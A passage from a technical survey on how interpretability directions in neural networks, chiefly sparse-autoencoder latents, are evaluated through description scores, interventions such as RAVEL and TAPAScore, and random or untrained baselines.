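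Comparing embeddings, the vectors a small model assigns to whole passages, takes less compute but worked less well. One method measures how close a description is to the passages that activate the latent, and its rank correlation with the human ratings was only 0.32. Another compares activating passages with each other, and its correlation with human odd-one-out accuracy was 0.48. Paulo and Belrose suspect that the embedding model gives too little weight to the token on which the latent fires.

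### Experts labelling independent components

*ICA Lens* reports a more intensive human study, in which experts labelled 150 randomly chosen independent components, 50 from each of three language models. Each component has a positive and a negative side, which can respond to different things, so the experts labelled the side with the strongest activation.

The annotator looked at high-scoring passages and, where the pattern was unclear, at middling, near-zero and opposite-sign ones too. They then wrote new sentences to test the label. For a component labelled "after", the sentence "I went outside to play after I finished my homework" produced a score of −22.4, and replacing "after" with "when" reduced it to −1.0. (This component's negative side was the active one.)

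The experts found a usable label for 142 of the 150 components and had high confidence in 127. More than a third of the labels were mainly about individual words. Others covered phrases, sentence structure or broader context, such as video-game discussions.

A second expert then tested the 127 high-confidence labels with new sentences, some meant to activate the component and some not. This expert judged 121 labels supported and 6 partly supported. However, the expert had seen the labels and wrote the test sentences, so the test was not blind.

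The results are good evidence that people can label most independent components when they have time and suitable tools. But "usable label" is a looser standard than predicting activations across ordinary text, so the 95 per cent success rate can't be compared with detection or fuzzing scores for SAE latents. In a fair comparison, the same experts would label both kinds of direction without knowing which was which.

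### Descriptions that are too narrow or too broad

Bolukbasi and colleagues warned in 2021 that a direction's strongest examples can misrepresent the rest of its range. Paulo and colleagues found a similar problem with SAE latents. Given only the strongest examples, the language model wrote concise, specific descriptions that were good at ruling out non-activating passages but missed many of the weaker activations. A test that also uses only the strongest examples won't detect those misses.

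Changes in a latent's meaning across its activation range may be part of the reason. Paulo and Belrose ran a version of the odd-one-out test in which all five passages activated the latent, but one came from a different part of the range. With four passages from the top tenth and one from the bottom tenth, Llama 3.1 70B picked out the weakly activating one 51 per cent of the time. If most latents detected one concept as present or absent, accuracy should have stayed near 20 per cent.

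Weak activations aren't necessarily meaningless, though. In the ordinary test, accuracy was up to 20 percentage points lower for the weakest tenth of activations than for the strongest tenth, but still well above chance. For the most interpretable latents, accuracy stayed above 75 per cent in every tenth.

One remedy is to write and test descriptions using examples from the whole activation range, though Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written from such a varied sample can be too broad to be meaningful. They test each description on ten passages from each tenth of the range, plus 100 that don't activate the latent.

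Broad descriptions can also score well. Suppose a latent fires in one passage in 10,000, and its description fits all of those passages but also 1 per cent of the others. A perfect judge shown 100 activating and 100 random passages would make one mistake on average, for an accuracy of 99.5 per cent. But in ordinary text, only about 1 per cent of the passages that fit the description would activate the latent.

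Smaller tests are even less likely to reveal the problem. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which proposes a structured language for describing such features, uses 50 activating and 50 random passages. A random sample of 50 would include at least one false match only about 40 per cent of the time.

The test is harder when the non-activating examples are near misses, such as passages with "the" in news reports for the latent that fires on "the" in legal documents. The sentence pairs in *ICA Lens* work this way, but someone has to write them by hand. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that choosing better non-activating examples still needs work. The odd-one-out test and MS have a similar weakness, because a direction for all sports could score as well as one for tennis if the other examples have nothing to do with sport.

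Short passages also favour directions that respond to local text. Paulo and colleagues expect their 32-token passages to miss features that depend on longer contexts. *ICA Lens* found that components with more extreme, less Gaussian activations tended to need less preceding text before they responded, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50 across the three models. Such components are easier to explain from their top examples, so a low description score may only mean that a direction depends on text the judge didn't see.

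### How much depends on the judge and the sample

The same direction can get different scores from different judges. In the odd-one-out test, Llama 3.1 8B found only 27 per cent of the intruders, barely better than guessing. The four larger models agreed with one another much more closely, with correlations between 0.85 and 0.91. Paulo and colleagues also found that smaller judges gave lower detection and fuzzing scores. Llama 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave similar scores on both tests, but Claude's simulation scores were higher. These models date from 2024, and newer judges could produce different scores.

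van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, kept the judge fixed and varied other choices. They scored latents from SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, then changed the text corpus, the random draw of activating examples, the model that wrote the descriptions or the wording of the descriptions. For each change, they computed the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between latents. They treat 0.75 or more as good and less than 0.5 as poor. The table gives three of their scores, with Pythia first and Apertus second.

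| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Text corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Model writing the description | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

The first row is the most worrying, because only the sample changed, not the corpus. A latent's simulation score on one sample was essentially useless for predicting its rank on the next. A change of corpus is harder to interpret, because a latent for program code may really be less interpretable on Wikipedia. But the scores were also unstable between two general collections of web text, which specialisation can't easily explain.

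Fuzzing agrees best with human ratings in Paulo and colleagues' study, but Van der Ben and colleagues find that it is sensitive even to rewording and advise against relying on it alone.

Some comparisons are still useful when intraclass correlations are low. The correlation depends on how much the latents differ, so it can be low simply because most are about equally interpretable. Averages over many latents are also steadier than individual scores. On Pythia, mean detection scores stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora, although mean simulation scores ranged from 0.567 to 0.705. Differences between types of SAE were mostly small and often reversed from one score to another, so van der Ben and colleagues conclude that a single corpus and a single draw can't show which type is better.

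They recommend repeating the evaluation with several draws and reporting how stable the scores are. Averaging the draws also helps if each contains some information. If the errors are independent, averaging five draws would raise the reliability of detection on Pythia from 0.18 to about 0.52, and reaching 0.75 would take about 14 draws. Averaging would help little for simulation, because the reliability of one draw is around zero.

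### Applying these tests to supervised directions

Paulo and colleagues compared SAE latents with neurons and found that the latents had significantly higher description scores, even when only the most active neurons on each token counted. Pach and colleagues also compared SAE latents with neurons. Klotz and colleagues included supervised classifiers as an upper bound for their SAEs, but scored them on how well they matched annotated concepts. None of these results shows how a supervised direction would score on detection, fuzzing or MS.

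The tests would be easy to adapt to supervised directions, whose labels could serve as the descriptions for detection or fuzzing. Each direction would need a threshold for counting as active, because its projection is rarely exactly zero, and the choice of threshold would affect the result. MS needs no threshold, but the rescaling that lowers neurons' scores would probably lower those of supervised directions too.

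A more revealing test would hide the label and have a language model describe the direction from its activations. This could show that a probe for "politician" actually detects people's names.

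## Testing directions by intervention

A detector can succeed on a concept that the rest of the network doesn't use. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the later layers compute the score for "harbour" from the first neuron alone. If the second neuron is 1 when the picture contains a boat and 0 otherwise, the direction (0, 1) detects boats without error, but changing the activation along it never changes the harbour score.

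An intervention can test whether a network uses its boat detector to compute the harbour score. We change the activation along the detector's direction, leave the rest of the activation alone, and measure what happens to the output. Looking at more pictures wouldn't answer the question, because boats and harbours often appear together, so the detector's activation would correlate with the harbour score even if the network didn't use it.

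### Comparing a concept with random directions

In 2020, Pfau and colleagues proposed one such test for image classifiers, called RCAV (robust concept activation vectors). As Doumanoglou and colleagues describe it, RCAV moves the activations of many images along a concept's direction and measures how the probability of a chosen class changes. It combines the changes into a score from −1 to 1. Scores near either end mean the concept consistently raises or lowers the probability, and 0 means no consistent effect.

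A simple score, ranging from −1 to 1, is the share of images for which adding a concept direction raises the probability of a class, minus the share for which it lowers that probability. If adding the "striped" direction raises the probability of "zebra" for 90 of 100 images and lowers it for 10, the score is 0.8.

Other directions could score as well as the concept's. In a two-class classifier whose later layers were exactly linear, almost any direction would push every image the same way and get a score of −1 or 1. RCAV therefore repeats the measurement with random directions and tests whether the concept's score differs significantly from theirs.

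Passing this test shows that a direction matters more than an arbitrary one, but the concept may not be the reason, because moving along the direction may change other concepts too.

### Why interventions should use the writing direction

RCAV originally moved activations along the detector's reading direction. This can make an unused concept appear to influence the output, or make a concept that does influence it appear irrelevant. Pahde and colleagues recommend moving activations along the writing direction instead, and Doumanoglou and colleagues follow them.

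Both errors are possible in the earlier model x = αs + βd, where α is the amount of boat in a patch, β is the amount of water, s = (1, 0) and d = (1, 1). The reading direction is w = (1, −1). Suppose the later layers use only the water, so the harbour score is β, the second entry of x. Adding s leaves the score unchanged, which correctly shows that boats have no influence. Adding w lowers the score by 1, which wrongly suggests that boats reduce it, when the fall comes from removing a unit of water.

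Suppose the harbour score is α + 2β, the sum of the two entries. One more unit of boat should raise the score by 1, and adding s does that. Adding w changes the score by 1 − 1 = 0, so the boat seems to have no effect on it.

A complete set of reading directions also determines the writing directions. In the example, the direction (0, 1) reads the water. The matrix with rows (1, −1) and (0, 1) has an inverse whose columns, (1, 0) and (1, 1), are the writing directions s and d. *ICA Lens* obtains writing directions for independent components the same way, with a pseudoinverse when there are fewer components than dimensions. Setting an SAE latent to zero also uses its writing direction, because this subtracts the latent's activation times its decoder direction from the reconstruction.

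### Swapping an attribute between two inputs

Interventions can also go wrong by producing activations that no real input would. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, reduce this risk by copying values from another input, which they call an *interchange intervention*. (The combination of old and copied values may still be unusual.)

To test whether a feature encodes a city's continent, researchers can run a language model on "Paris is in the continent of" and on "Tokyo is a large city", then replace the feature's value in the Paris run with its value from the Tokyo run. If the model now outputs "Asia", it uses the feature to determine the continent. They then make the same replacement with the prompt "People in Paris speak". If the feature encodes only the continent, the model should still output "French".

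They score a feature F for an attribute A as follows:

- **Cause** is the share of prompts about A for which the model gives the second entity's value after the swap.
- **Iso** is the share of prompts about another attribute for which the model keeps the first entity's value, averaged over all other attributes.
- **Disentangle** is (Cause + Iso) / 2.

The dataset covers 23 attributes of five types of entity: cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Huang and colleagues tested several methods on Llama2-7B, a language model with 32 layers, by intervening at the last token of the entity's name. A "feature" here is usually a set of directions, containing between about 1 per cent and half of those available.

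PCA and the SAE learn their directions without labels, but a sparse classifier then uses labels to choose the directions that predict each attribute, so these methods are not fully unsupervised. RLAP (relaxed linear adversarial probe) uses attribute labels to find directions whose removal stops a linear classifier from predicting the attribute.

The remaining methods learn from the results of swaps. DBM (differential binary masking) selects neurons and DAS (distributed alignment search) learns new directions, in both cases so that swapping them produces the second entity's answer. The multi-task versions, MDBM and MDAS, also learn to leave answers about other attributes unchanged. The table gives each method's Disentangle score, in per cent, at its best layer.

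| Method | New entities | New prompts | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDAS | 60.1 | 65.6 | Swaps |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 | Swaps |
| MDBM | 53.7 | 53.9 | Swaps |
| DBM | 52.2 | 49.8 | Swaps |
| RLAP | 48.8 | 50.9 | Attribute labels |
| SAE | 48.6 | 46.8 | None |
| Swap the whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 | None |
| PCA | 39.5 | 39.1 | None |

The methods with more supervision generally scored higher. An intervention that changed nothing would still have a Disentangle score of about 48, because its Cause would be about 0 and its Iso would equal the model's ordinary accuracy of 94 to 97 per cent. The SAE and RLAP scored only slightly above this baseline, and PCA scored below it.

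The methods trained on swaps also had an advantage, because their training objective closely resembles the test. MDAS optimises both Cause and Iso, so its score is better seen as a target for other methods than as a neutral comparison.

The table allows a fairer comparison between neurons and learned directions. DBM and DAS have the same kind of supervision, as do MDBM and MDAS. In each pair, the method that learns directions scored between 4 and 12 points higher than the one that selects neurons. RLAP and DAS both swap activations within a learned subspace. RLAP chooses the subspace by what a classifier can decode, while DAS chooses it by its effect on the answer and scored 6 to 8 points higher.

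No row combines SAE latents with selection by swaps, so the SAE's low score may be partly due to the classifier that chose its latents. The score may also be low because Huang and colleagues trained the SAE on only 100,000 sentences for each entity type, and because its reconstruction is imperfect, whereas the other methods can convert activations to their new directions and back without loss. Chanin reports a mean Disentangle score of 70.6 per cent for a larger public SAE on Gemma 2 2B. The two scores aren't directly comparable because the models differ, but SAEs can clearly score higher than 48.6 per cent.

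Chanin also found that the combined score, Disentangle, varies much less across random seeds than Cause does. Two single runs must differ by at least 0.4 percentage points in Disentangle for the difference to be reliable, compared with 7.5 points in Cause. If Disentangle is the same simple average of Cause and Iso, runs with a higher Cause must usually have had a lower Iso.

Being able to read an attribute was not enough to isolate it. At layer 7, linear probes identified the country of unseen cities with 78 per cent accuracy and the continent with 96 per cent. But MDAS didn't reach its best Disentangle score for country until layer 16, after Iso had risen from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8. (On new prompts about familiar entities, the probes were almost perfectly accurate for every attribute, but they could achieve that by recognising each entity.)

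None of the five supervised methods could isolate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude. A low Iso score can also come from a real dependence between attributes rather than a fault in the method. A city's country determines its continent, so a model with consistent knowledge should not place Paris in Japan and still answer "Europe" for its continent.

### Using probes to judge an intervention

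*SAEBench* includes two tests that set SAE latents to zero and measure the effect on linear probes instead of on the model's answers. Both are based on earlier work by Marks and colleagues.

*Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased probe. For example, if all the doctors in the training text are men and all the nurses are women, a probe trained to recognise profession will rely partly on gender. The test sets the N latents most associated with gender to zero and measures how much of the bias disappears. Suppose the biased probe is 60 per cent accurate on balanced text, and a probe trained without the bias is 90 per cent accurate. If zeroing the latents raises the biased probe's accuracy to 75 per cent, it has removed half of the bias.

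*Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) tests whether removing the latents associated with one class damages that class's probe more than the probes for other classes. *ICA Lens* explains it with AG News, a collection of news articles sorted into classes such as "World". The test trains a separate probe for each class, finds the N latents most associated with "World", sets them to zero and measures every probe's accuracy again. The score is the "World" probe's loss in accuracy minus the average loss of the others. If the "World" probe loses 0.30 and the others lose 0.05 on average, the score is 0.25.

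A high score on either test suggests that a few latents carry the information one probe uses but little of what the other probes use. It doesn't show that the language model uses this information, because the score depends on a probe's output, not the model's answer.

*ICA Lens* compared independent components with public SAEs on TPP, using three small language models. The independent components did better at small and moderate N, while the SAEs matched or beat them at larger N. Basis size may partly explain this, since the same N is a much larger fraction of a compact basis than of an SAE dictionary.

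Chanin's audit gives reasons to doubt such comparisons. On a fixed SAE, the mean TPP score with N = 50 was 0.094, and two single runs had to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be reliable. With N = 50 or higher, TPP scores fell as SAEs were trained for longer. SCR scores with N = 10 also fell during training for two of four SAEs.

On 35 SAEs trained on synthetic data, Chanin compared TPP and SCR scores with how closely the learned directions matched the true ones. At N = 10, the rank correlation was −0.03 for TPP and 0.65 for SCR. At N = 500, it was 0.60 for TPP and −0.64 for SCR, so the choice of N can reverse the conclusion. Even at N = 10, SCR ranked 11 of the trained SAEs above an ideal one that used the true features. Chanin recommends avoiding both tests, and *ICA Lens* also cautions against relying on TPP alone.

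### Matching a group of latents to an attribute

Klotz and colleagues intervene on the image instead of the activation. They change one attribute in a picture and check whether the latents matched to that attribute respond. This tests whether the latents track the attribute or something that usually accompanies it. It doesn't test whether the model uses those latents. One latent matched to "sports ball" responded most strongly to four tennis-related pictures, one of which contained no visible ball. Removing the ball from a tennis picture might not switch such a latent off.

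Before testing the response, they find the latents for each attribute with their *fully-binary matching pursuit*, the greedy method outlined earlier, which builds a group one latent at a time. It treats every latent as either firing (an activation above 0) or not. Firing on an image that an earlier latent has already covered counts as a false alarm, so the method favours latents that cover new images.

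To choose each latent, they recommend a score that gives more weight to precision P than to recall R,

F₀.₅ = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R).

Suppose 10 images have an attribute. Latent A fires on four of them and nowhere else. Latent B fires on nine of them and on five other images. B has the higher F1 score (0.75 against 0.57), but A has the higher F₀.₅ (0.77 against 0.68). If the method starts with A, it can add a latent C that fires on five of the remaining images and nowhere else, which gives the pair an F1 of 0.95. If it starts with B, adding latents can't remove the five false positives, so the F1 can't exceed 0.80.

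This calculation assumes that a group fires when *any* of its latents does. The printed formula for the matching score joins the latents with ∧ (AND), so that a group would fire only when *all* of them do, but this is almost certainly a misprint for ∨ (OR). The algorithm, the accompanying explanation and the formula for the image test all use OR. With AND, the pair of A and C would never fire and would have an F1 of 0, and latents chosen to cover different images would usually do worse together than alone. Klotz and colleagues report higher scores for groups than for single latents.

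The overall *MATCHScore* is the mean F1 over attributes. A larger dictionary offers more candidates, so more of them will match an attribute by chance. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score of an untrained SAE:

ΔMATCHScore = MATCHScore − F1 of the untrained SAE.

If a trained SAE scores 0.45 and an untrained one of the same size scores 0.15, the adjusted score is 0.30.

They normally allow up to three latents per group, because scores level off beyond that. Choosing the latents with the best individual scores works poorly. In one type of SAE trained on COCO, groups of ten chosen that way had adjusted scores of 0.08 with 256 latents and 0.16 with 2,048. The greedy method scored 0.34 and 0.40.

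### Paired images and the TAPAScore

Klotz and colleagues edited photographs with Flux2, an image-generation model, to create pairs of images that differ in one attribute. For the CUB birds, they replaced one attribute with another, such as a solid breast pattern with a spotted one, and tried to keep the bird's pose and background the same. For the everyday scenes in COCO, they only removed objects, because added objects often looked unrealistic.

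They kept 2,933 pairs of birds, covering 43 attributes, and 2,534 pairs of scenes, covering 79 kinds of object. People checked every pair of scenes, but only the bird pairs that a classifier had flagged. A later blind check suggested that roughly 10 per cent of the unflagged bird pairs were faulty.

The *targeted attribute perturbation alignment score* (TAPAScore) measures whether the right groups switch on and off. Let zᵢ be 1 if latent i fires on the original image and 0 if not, and let ẑᵢ be the same for the edited image. For one pair,

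δ_add = max ẑᵢ − max zᵢ, over the latents matched to the added attribute,

δ_rem = max ẑᵢ − max zᵢ, over the latents matched to the removed attribute.

The maximum is 1 if any latent in the group fires. Averaging over all pairs gives Δ_add and Δ_rem, and

TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem.

Suppose an edit changes a bird's belly from solid to striped, and the latents respond like this:

| Latent | Matched attribute | Original | Edited |
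|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Striped | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | Striped | 0 | 1 |
| 77 | Striped | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Solid | 1 | 0 |
| 31 | Solid | 1 | 1 |

The "striped" group switches on, so δ_add = 1 − 0 = 1. In the "solid" group, latent 5 stops firing but latent 31 doesn't, so δ_rem = 1 − 1 = 0. The pair contributes 1 − 0 = 1. If latent 31 had also stopped, δ_rem would be −1 and the pair would contribute 2, the maximum.

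For the COCO scenes, nothing is added and Δ_add is set to 0, so the highest possible score is 1, compared with 2 for the birds. The score also ignores changes in how strongly a latent fires. If latent 31 had dropped from 5 to 0.1, it would still count as firing.

A group might switch because many latents change whenever Flux2 redraws an image. To check this, Klotz and colleagues measured how often the groups for unedited attributes switched on or off, and found rates of 21 per cent for birds and 12 per cent for scenes. They consider these rates low, but 21 per cent is not negligible. Random switches in both directions tend to cancel in the TAPAScore, so they affect the average less, but the score doesn't show how often they happen.

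### Larger dictionaries match better but may respond worse

Klotz and colleagues trained SAEs of six sizes, doubling from 128 to 4,096 latents, on the image representations of CLIP and of DINOv2, another vision model. They compared four types of SAE. TopK keeps the 32 largest activations for each image, while BatchTopK applies a similar limit across a batch of images. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka learns smaller dictionaries nested within larger ones.

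The table shows how the scores changed with the number of latents for SAEs trained on CLIP. "Matching" is the ΔMATCHScore on the original images, and "response" is the TAPAScore on the edited pairs.

| SAE | Matching, birds | Response, birds | Matching, scenes | Response, scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Best at 2,048 | Peaks early, then falls sharply | Levels off at 512–1,024 | Falls at larger sizes |
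| BatchTopK | Best at 512 | Follows matching | Stable or rising | Falls at larger sizes |
| Matryoshka | Best at 256 | Follows matching | Stable or rising | Best at 2,048 |
| JumpReLU | Rises from 256 to 4,096 | Roughly stable | Levels off near 2,048 | Falls only at 4,096 |

For TopK SAEs on birds, increasing the dictionary from 512 to 2,048 latents improved the match with the annotations but made the matched latents less likely to respond correctly when the attribute changed. This was the clearest case of better matching with worse responses, though a similar gap appeared on scenes for every SAE type except Matryoshka. Across all SAEs trained on CLIP, matching and response were positively correlated on birds. On scenes, the correlation was close to zero for the greedy groups and negative for single latents.

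One possible explanation is that latents in larger dictionaries are more specialised. For example, a latent might fire on striped bellies only in certain species. Several such latents can match the annotations well because the photographs contain the usual combinations of species and pattern. But an edited image may contain an unusual combination that none of them fires on.

The pattern did not fully hold for BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on birds, where matching itself became worse beyond 512 and 256 latents, respectively. Their reconstruction error on unseen bird images also rose with dictionary size, which Klotz and colleagues interpret as overfitting. The bird results for these two SAE types may therefore reflect too little training data as much as too many latents. Overfitting is a less likely explanation on scenes, where reconstruction kept improving.

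The decline was also weaker with DINOv2. On scenes, the TAPAScore fell only slightly at the largest sizes, and on birds the Matryoshka SAEs responded best at those sizes. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes as the best compromise, which is reasonable advice for SAEs like theirs. But their largest dictionary had 4,096 latents, far fewer than the 131,000 in some language-model SAEs, so the results are weak evidence about dictionaries that large.

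## Random and untrained baselines

A direction can get a high score for reasons unrelated to its interpretability. The dictionary may be so large that every concept matches some direction in it, or the network's inputs may already contain the structure behind the score. To rule out such causes, researchers compare the score with one recomputed using random directions, network weights or labels. The table lists five of these comparisons.

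| Null comparison | What stays the same | What a clear win over it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Random rotation of the basis | The layer's information, the number of directions and the angles between them | Any set of axes in the layer would score as well |
| Random directions | The layer and the data | An arbitrary direction would detect the concept, or change the output, as well |
| Dictionary with random weights | The layer, the dictionary's size and its sparsity | Size and sparsity alone produce the score |
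| Trained dictionary on an untrained network | The architecture, the inputs and the way the dictionary learns | The score comes from the inputs or the architecture, not from what the network learned |
| Shuffled labels | The activations and the procedure for searching or fitting | The procedure would find a good match for any labels |

A basis can be more interpretable than random directions but no more interpretable than one from an untrained network. For example, latents that respond to single words score much higher than random directions, but an SAE can also find such latents in an untrained network.

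### Rotating the natural basis

Bau and colleagues tested whether neurons are more interpretable than arbitrary directions in the same layer. Szegedy and colleagues had argued in 2013 that random combinations of high-level neurons were as interpretable as single ones.

Bau and colleagues took activation vectors from the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, multiplied each vector by a random rotation matrix, and labelled the new axes. The new axes detected 80 per cent fewer distinct concepts than the original channels. If interpretable directions were common, the new axes should have detected different concepts, but about as many of them. Partial rotations also reduced the number of distinct concepts, and larger ones reduced it more.

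The rotation loses no information, because the later layers can undo it. In the longer version of the study, Zhou and colleagues retrained AlexNet's later layers to recognise scenes. Accuracy was 51.7 per cent with rotated activations and 51.9 per cent with unrotated ones. They also repeated the full rotation ten times on two networks, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the number of concepts fell in both.

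The experiment shows that this layer's neurons line up with Broden's concepts far better than random axes do, but a learned rotation can still do better. The result comes from a layer that applies a nonlinear function to each neuron. In a transformer's residual stream, which has no privileged basis, a random rotation should matter much less. An SAE that beats the individual dimensions there may have beaten a baseline that is little better than a random basis.

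Training methods can also weaken the alignment. Batch normalisation, which rescales each channel's activations during training, significantly reduced the number of concepts AlexNet detected, although accuracy rose slightly. Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation lets a network rotate its axes more easily as it learns.

### Dictionaries trained on untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

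- the ordinary trained model
- the model before any training
- a model with random weights that have the same mean and variance as the trained ones
- the same, but with the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output)
- a control, which is the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's input vector.

A language model described and scored 100 latents sampled from each SAE, mainly by fuzzing. In the largest model, the results for the trained network and the three random ones overlapped, while the control was near chance. Reconstruction scores were also often similar. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models.

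One latent from a random network fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Such a latent is easy to describe, and it only requires the network to represent a token in much the same way each time, which random weights can do. If an input is a sparse combination of features, x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, a sparse combination of the same features in new directions. Heap and colleagues found signs in small experiments that random layers may even make activations sparser, but they don't settle whether preserving sparsity or increasing it matters more in transformers.

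Another measure did separate the networks. Heap and colleagues used entropy to calculate how widely a latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained network, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random networks, it tended to stay lower. Only the trained network had latents that fired on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well.

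The results from untrained networks show that a high average description score is poor evidence that an SAE has found something the network learned. The individual scores can still be correct, because a latent for "Stark" is interpretable even in an untrained network. The average is also insensitive to the quality of the SAE. On Pythia-1B, a deliberately tiny SAE with four active latents per token reconstructed the activations much worse than the standard one but had similar description scores.

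Some earlier studies found clearer differences between trained and random models. Bricken and colleagues (2023) found that description scores distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones, which Heap and colleagues consider consistent with their own results for small models. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that language may be unusual because many of its concepts are already rare and distinct in the input, whereas a chess concept such as a knight fork need not be.

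### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and made parts of the SAE random. They used three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder**: the writing directions stay at their random starting values, but the encoder learns.
- **Frozen encoder**: the reading directions stay random, but the thresholds and the decoder learn.
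- **Soft-frozen decoder**: each writing direction can move, but its cosine with its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.

The table shows their results for SAEs with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Probing is measured by the accuracy of the best single latent, and editing by the Disentangle score from *RAVEL*.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
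| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen SAE also had an average description score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs and that current scores can't be used to confirm that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

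It is too strong to say that the baselines match trained SAEs. The paper's summary uses the best baseline for each score, and no single baseline is close on all of them. Across three layers from two language models, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each comparison used only three random seeds, so the differences that were not significant may also be real.

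The baselines are also less random than they sound. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has essentially no chance of lying within the permitted region around any starting direction, which rules out close alignment. But a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that starting point. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, the best of 73,728 random directions would typically reach only about 0.09. When the team raised the minimum cosine with the starting point to 0.95, which limits the cosine with such a feature to 0.31, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. These losses are modest, so the scores are still weak evidence of how closely the writing directions match features.

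The frozen decoder is also a weak test of detection, because probing and description scores depend on when a latent fires. The encoder determines this, and here it is fully trained. The frozen encoder is therefore the relevant baseline for these scores. Its best latents reached a probing accuracy of 0.64, achieving 62 per cent of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing (0.50). On the description test, where guessing also gives 0.50, only about 30 per cent of its latents scored above 0.7. Training clearly improves the detectors, although random ones do better than one might expect.

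The editing scores also need to be compared with the score of an intervention that changes nothing, which was about 0.48 in Huang and colleagues' experiments. In the other two layers tested, the trained SAEs scored 0.51 to 0.53 and the random baselines 0.48 to 0.52. If changing nothing would score roughly 0.48 here too, the trained SAEs and random baselines scored similarly in those layers mainly because neither edited well.

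### Lucky matches in large dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a large number of latents alone can raise probing scores, because some of the tens of thousands will correlate with a concept by chance. This can happen in two ways, which need different corrections.

First, a latent can match a concept's labels by luck. Suppose 100 examples have labels for a concept, half of them positive, and each latent fires at random on half of the examples. A single latent matches about 50 labels, give or take 5. The best of 512 latents typically matches 65, and the best of 73,728 matches 71. On new examples, the best latent's accuracy falls back to about 50 per cent.

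The second is that some directions align with a concept by chance. Suppose a layer's activations vary equally in 20 dimensions, and a concept corresponds to one direction in that space. The projection onto a random direction typically has an absolute correlation of about 0.2 with the concept. For the best of 512 random directions, the correlation is typically 0.6, and for the best of 73,728 it is 0.8. These correlations would persist on new examples, so a validation split can't remove them. Scoring a random or untrained dictionary of the same size can show how much they contribute to the score, which is why Klotz and colleagues subtract an untrained SAE's score.

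The random directions should also match the covariance of the activations. When Korznikov and colleagues sampled the frozen decoder's directions this way instead of uniformly, its explained variance rose from 0.43 to 0.57. Uniform sampling puts many directions where the activations vary little, which makes the baseline too easy to beat.

Shuffling the labels tests whether a match between a latent and a concept could be due to chance in the sample. Each shuffle must repeat the whole search, including the choice of the best latent. If the best real match beats the best shuffled match in 990 of 1,000 shuffles, chance in the sample is an unlikely explanation. For image regions, it makes sense to swap whole annotations between images, because scattering the labelled pixels would destroy the regions' shapes and make the null comparison too easy to beat. Shuffling doesn't test whether a learned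 direction matches the concept better than a random one would, because a random direction with a correlation of 0.8 would also easily beat its own shuffled scores.

Supervised directions should also be checked against a baseline trained on shuffled labels. A linear classifier in 2,304 dimensions can usually separate 1,000 training examples perfectly, whatever their labels. If it is trained on shuffled labels, its accuracy on new examples should be no better than guessing. If it is better, the training and test examples probably overlap.

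Dictionary size matters much less when we match directions by angle. In D dimensions, the probability that a random direction has a cosine of at least t with a given direction is at most exp(−Dt²/2). With D = 2,304 and t = 0.2, this bound is about 10⁻²⁰, so even a dictionary with millions of latents would almost never contain such a match by chance.

### Synthetic data with known features

On synthetic data, researchers know the true directions and can check whether an SAE has found them. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 random feature directions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE as many latents as there were features, and the correct sparsity. A feature counted as recovered if some latent's writing direction had a cosine above 0.8 with it. The best of 3,200 random directions would typically reach a cosine of only 0.34 with a given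 feature.

When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs did about as badly, while a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them. When some features were much rarer than others, all four types explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK then recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most common.

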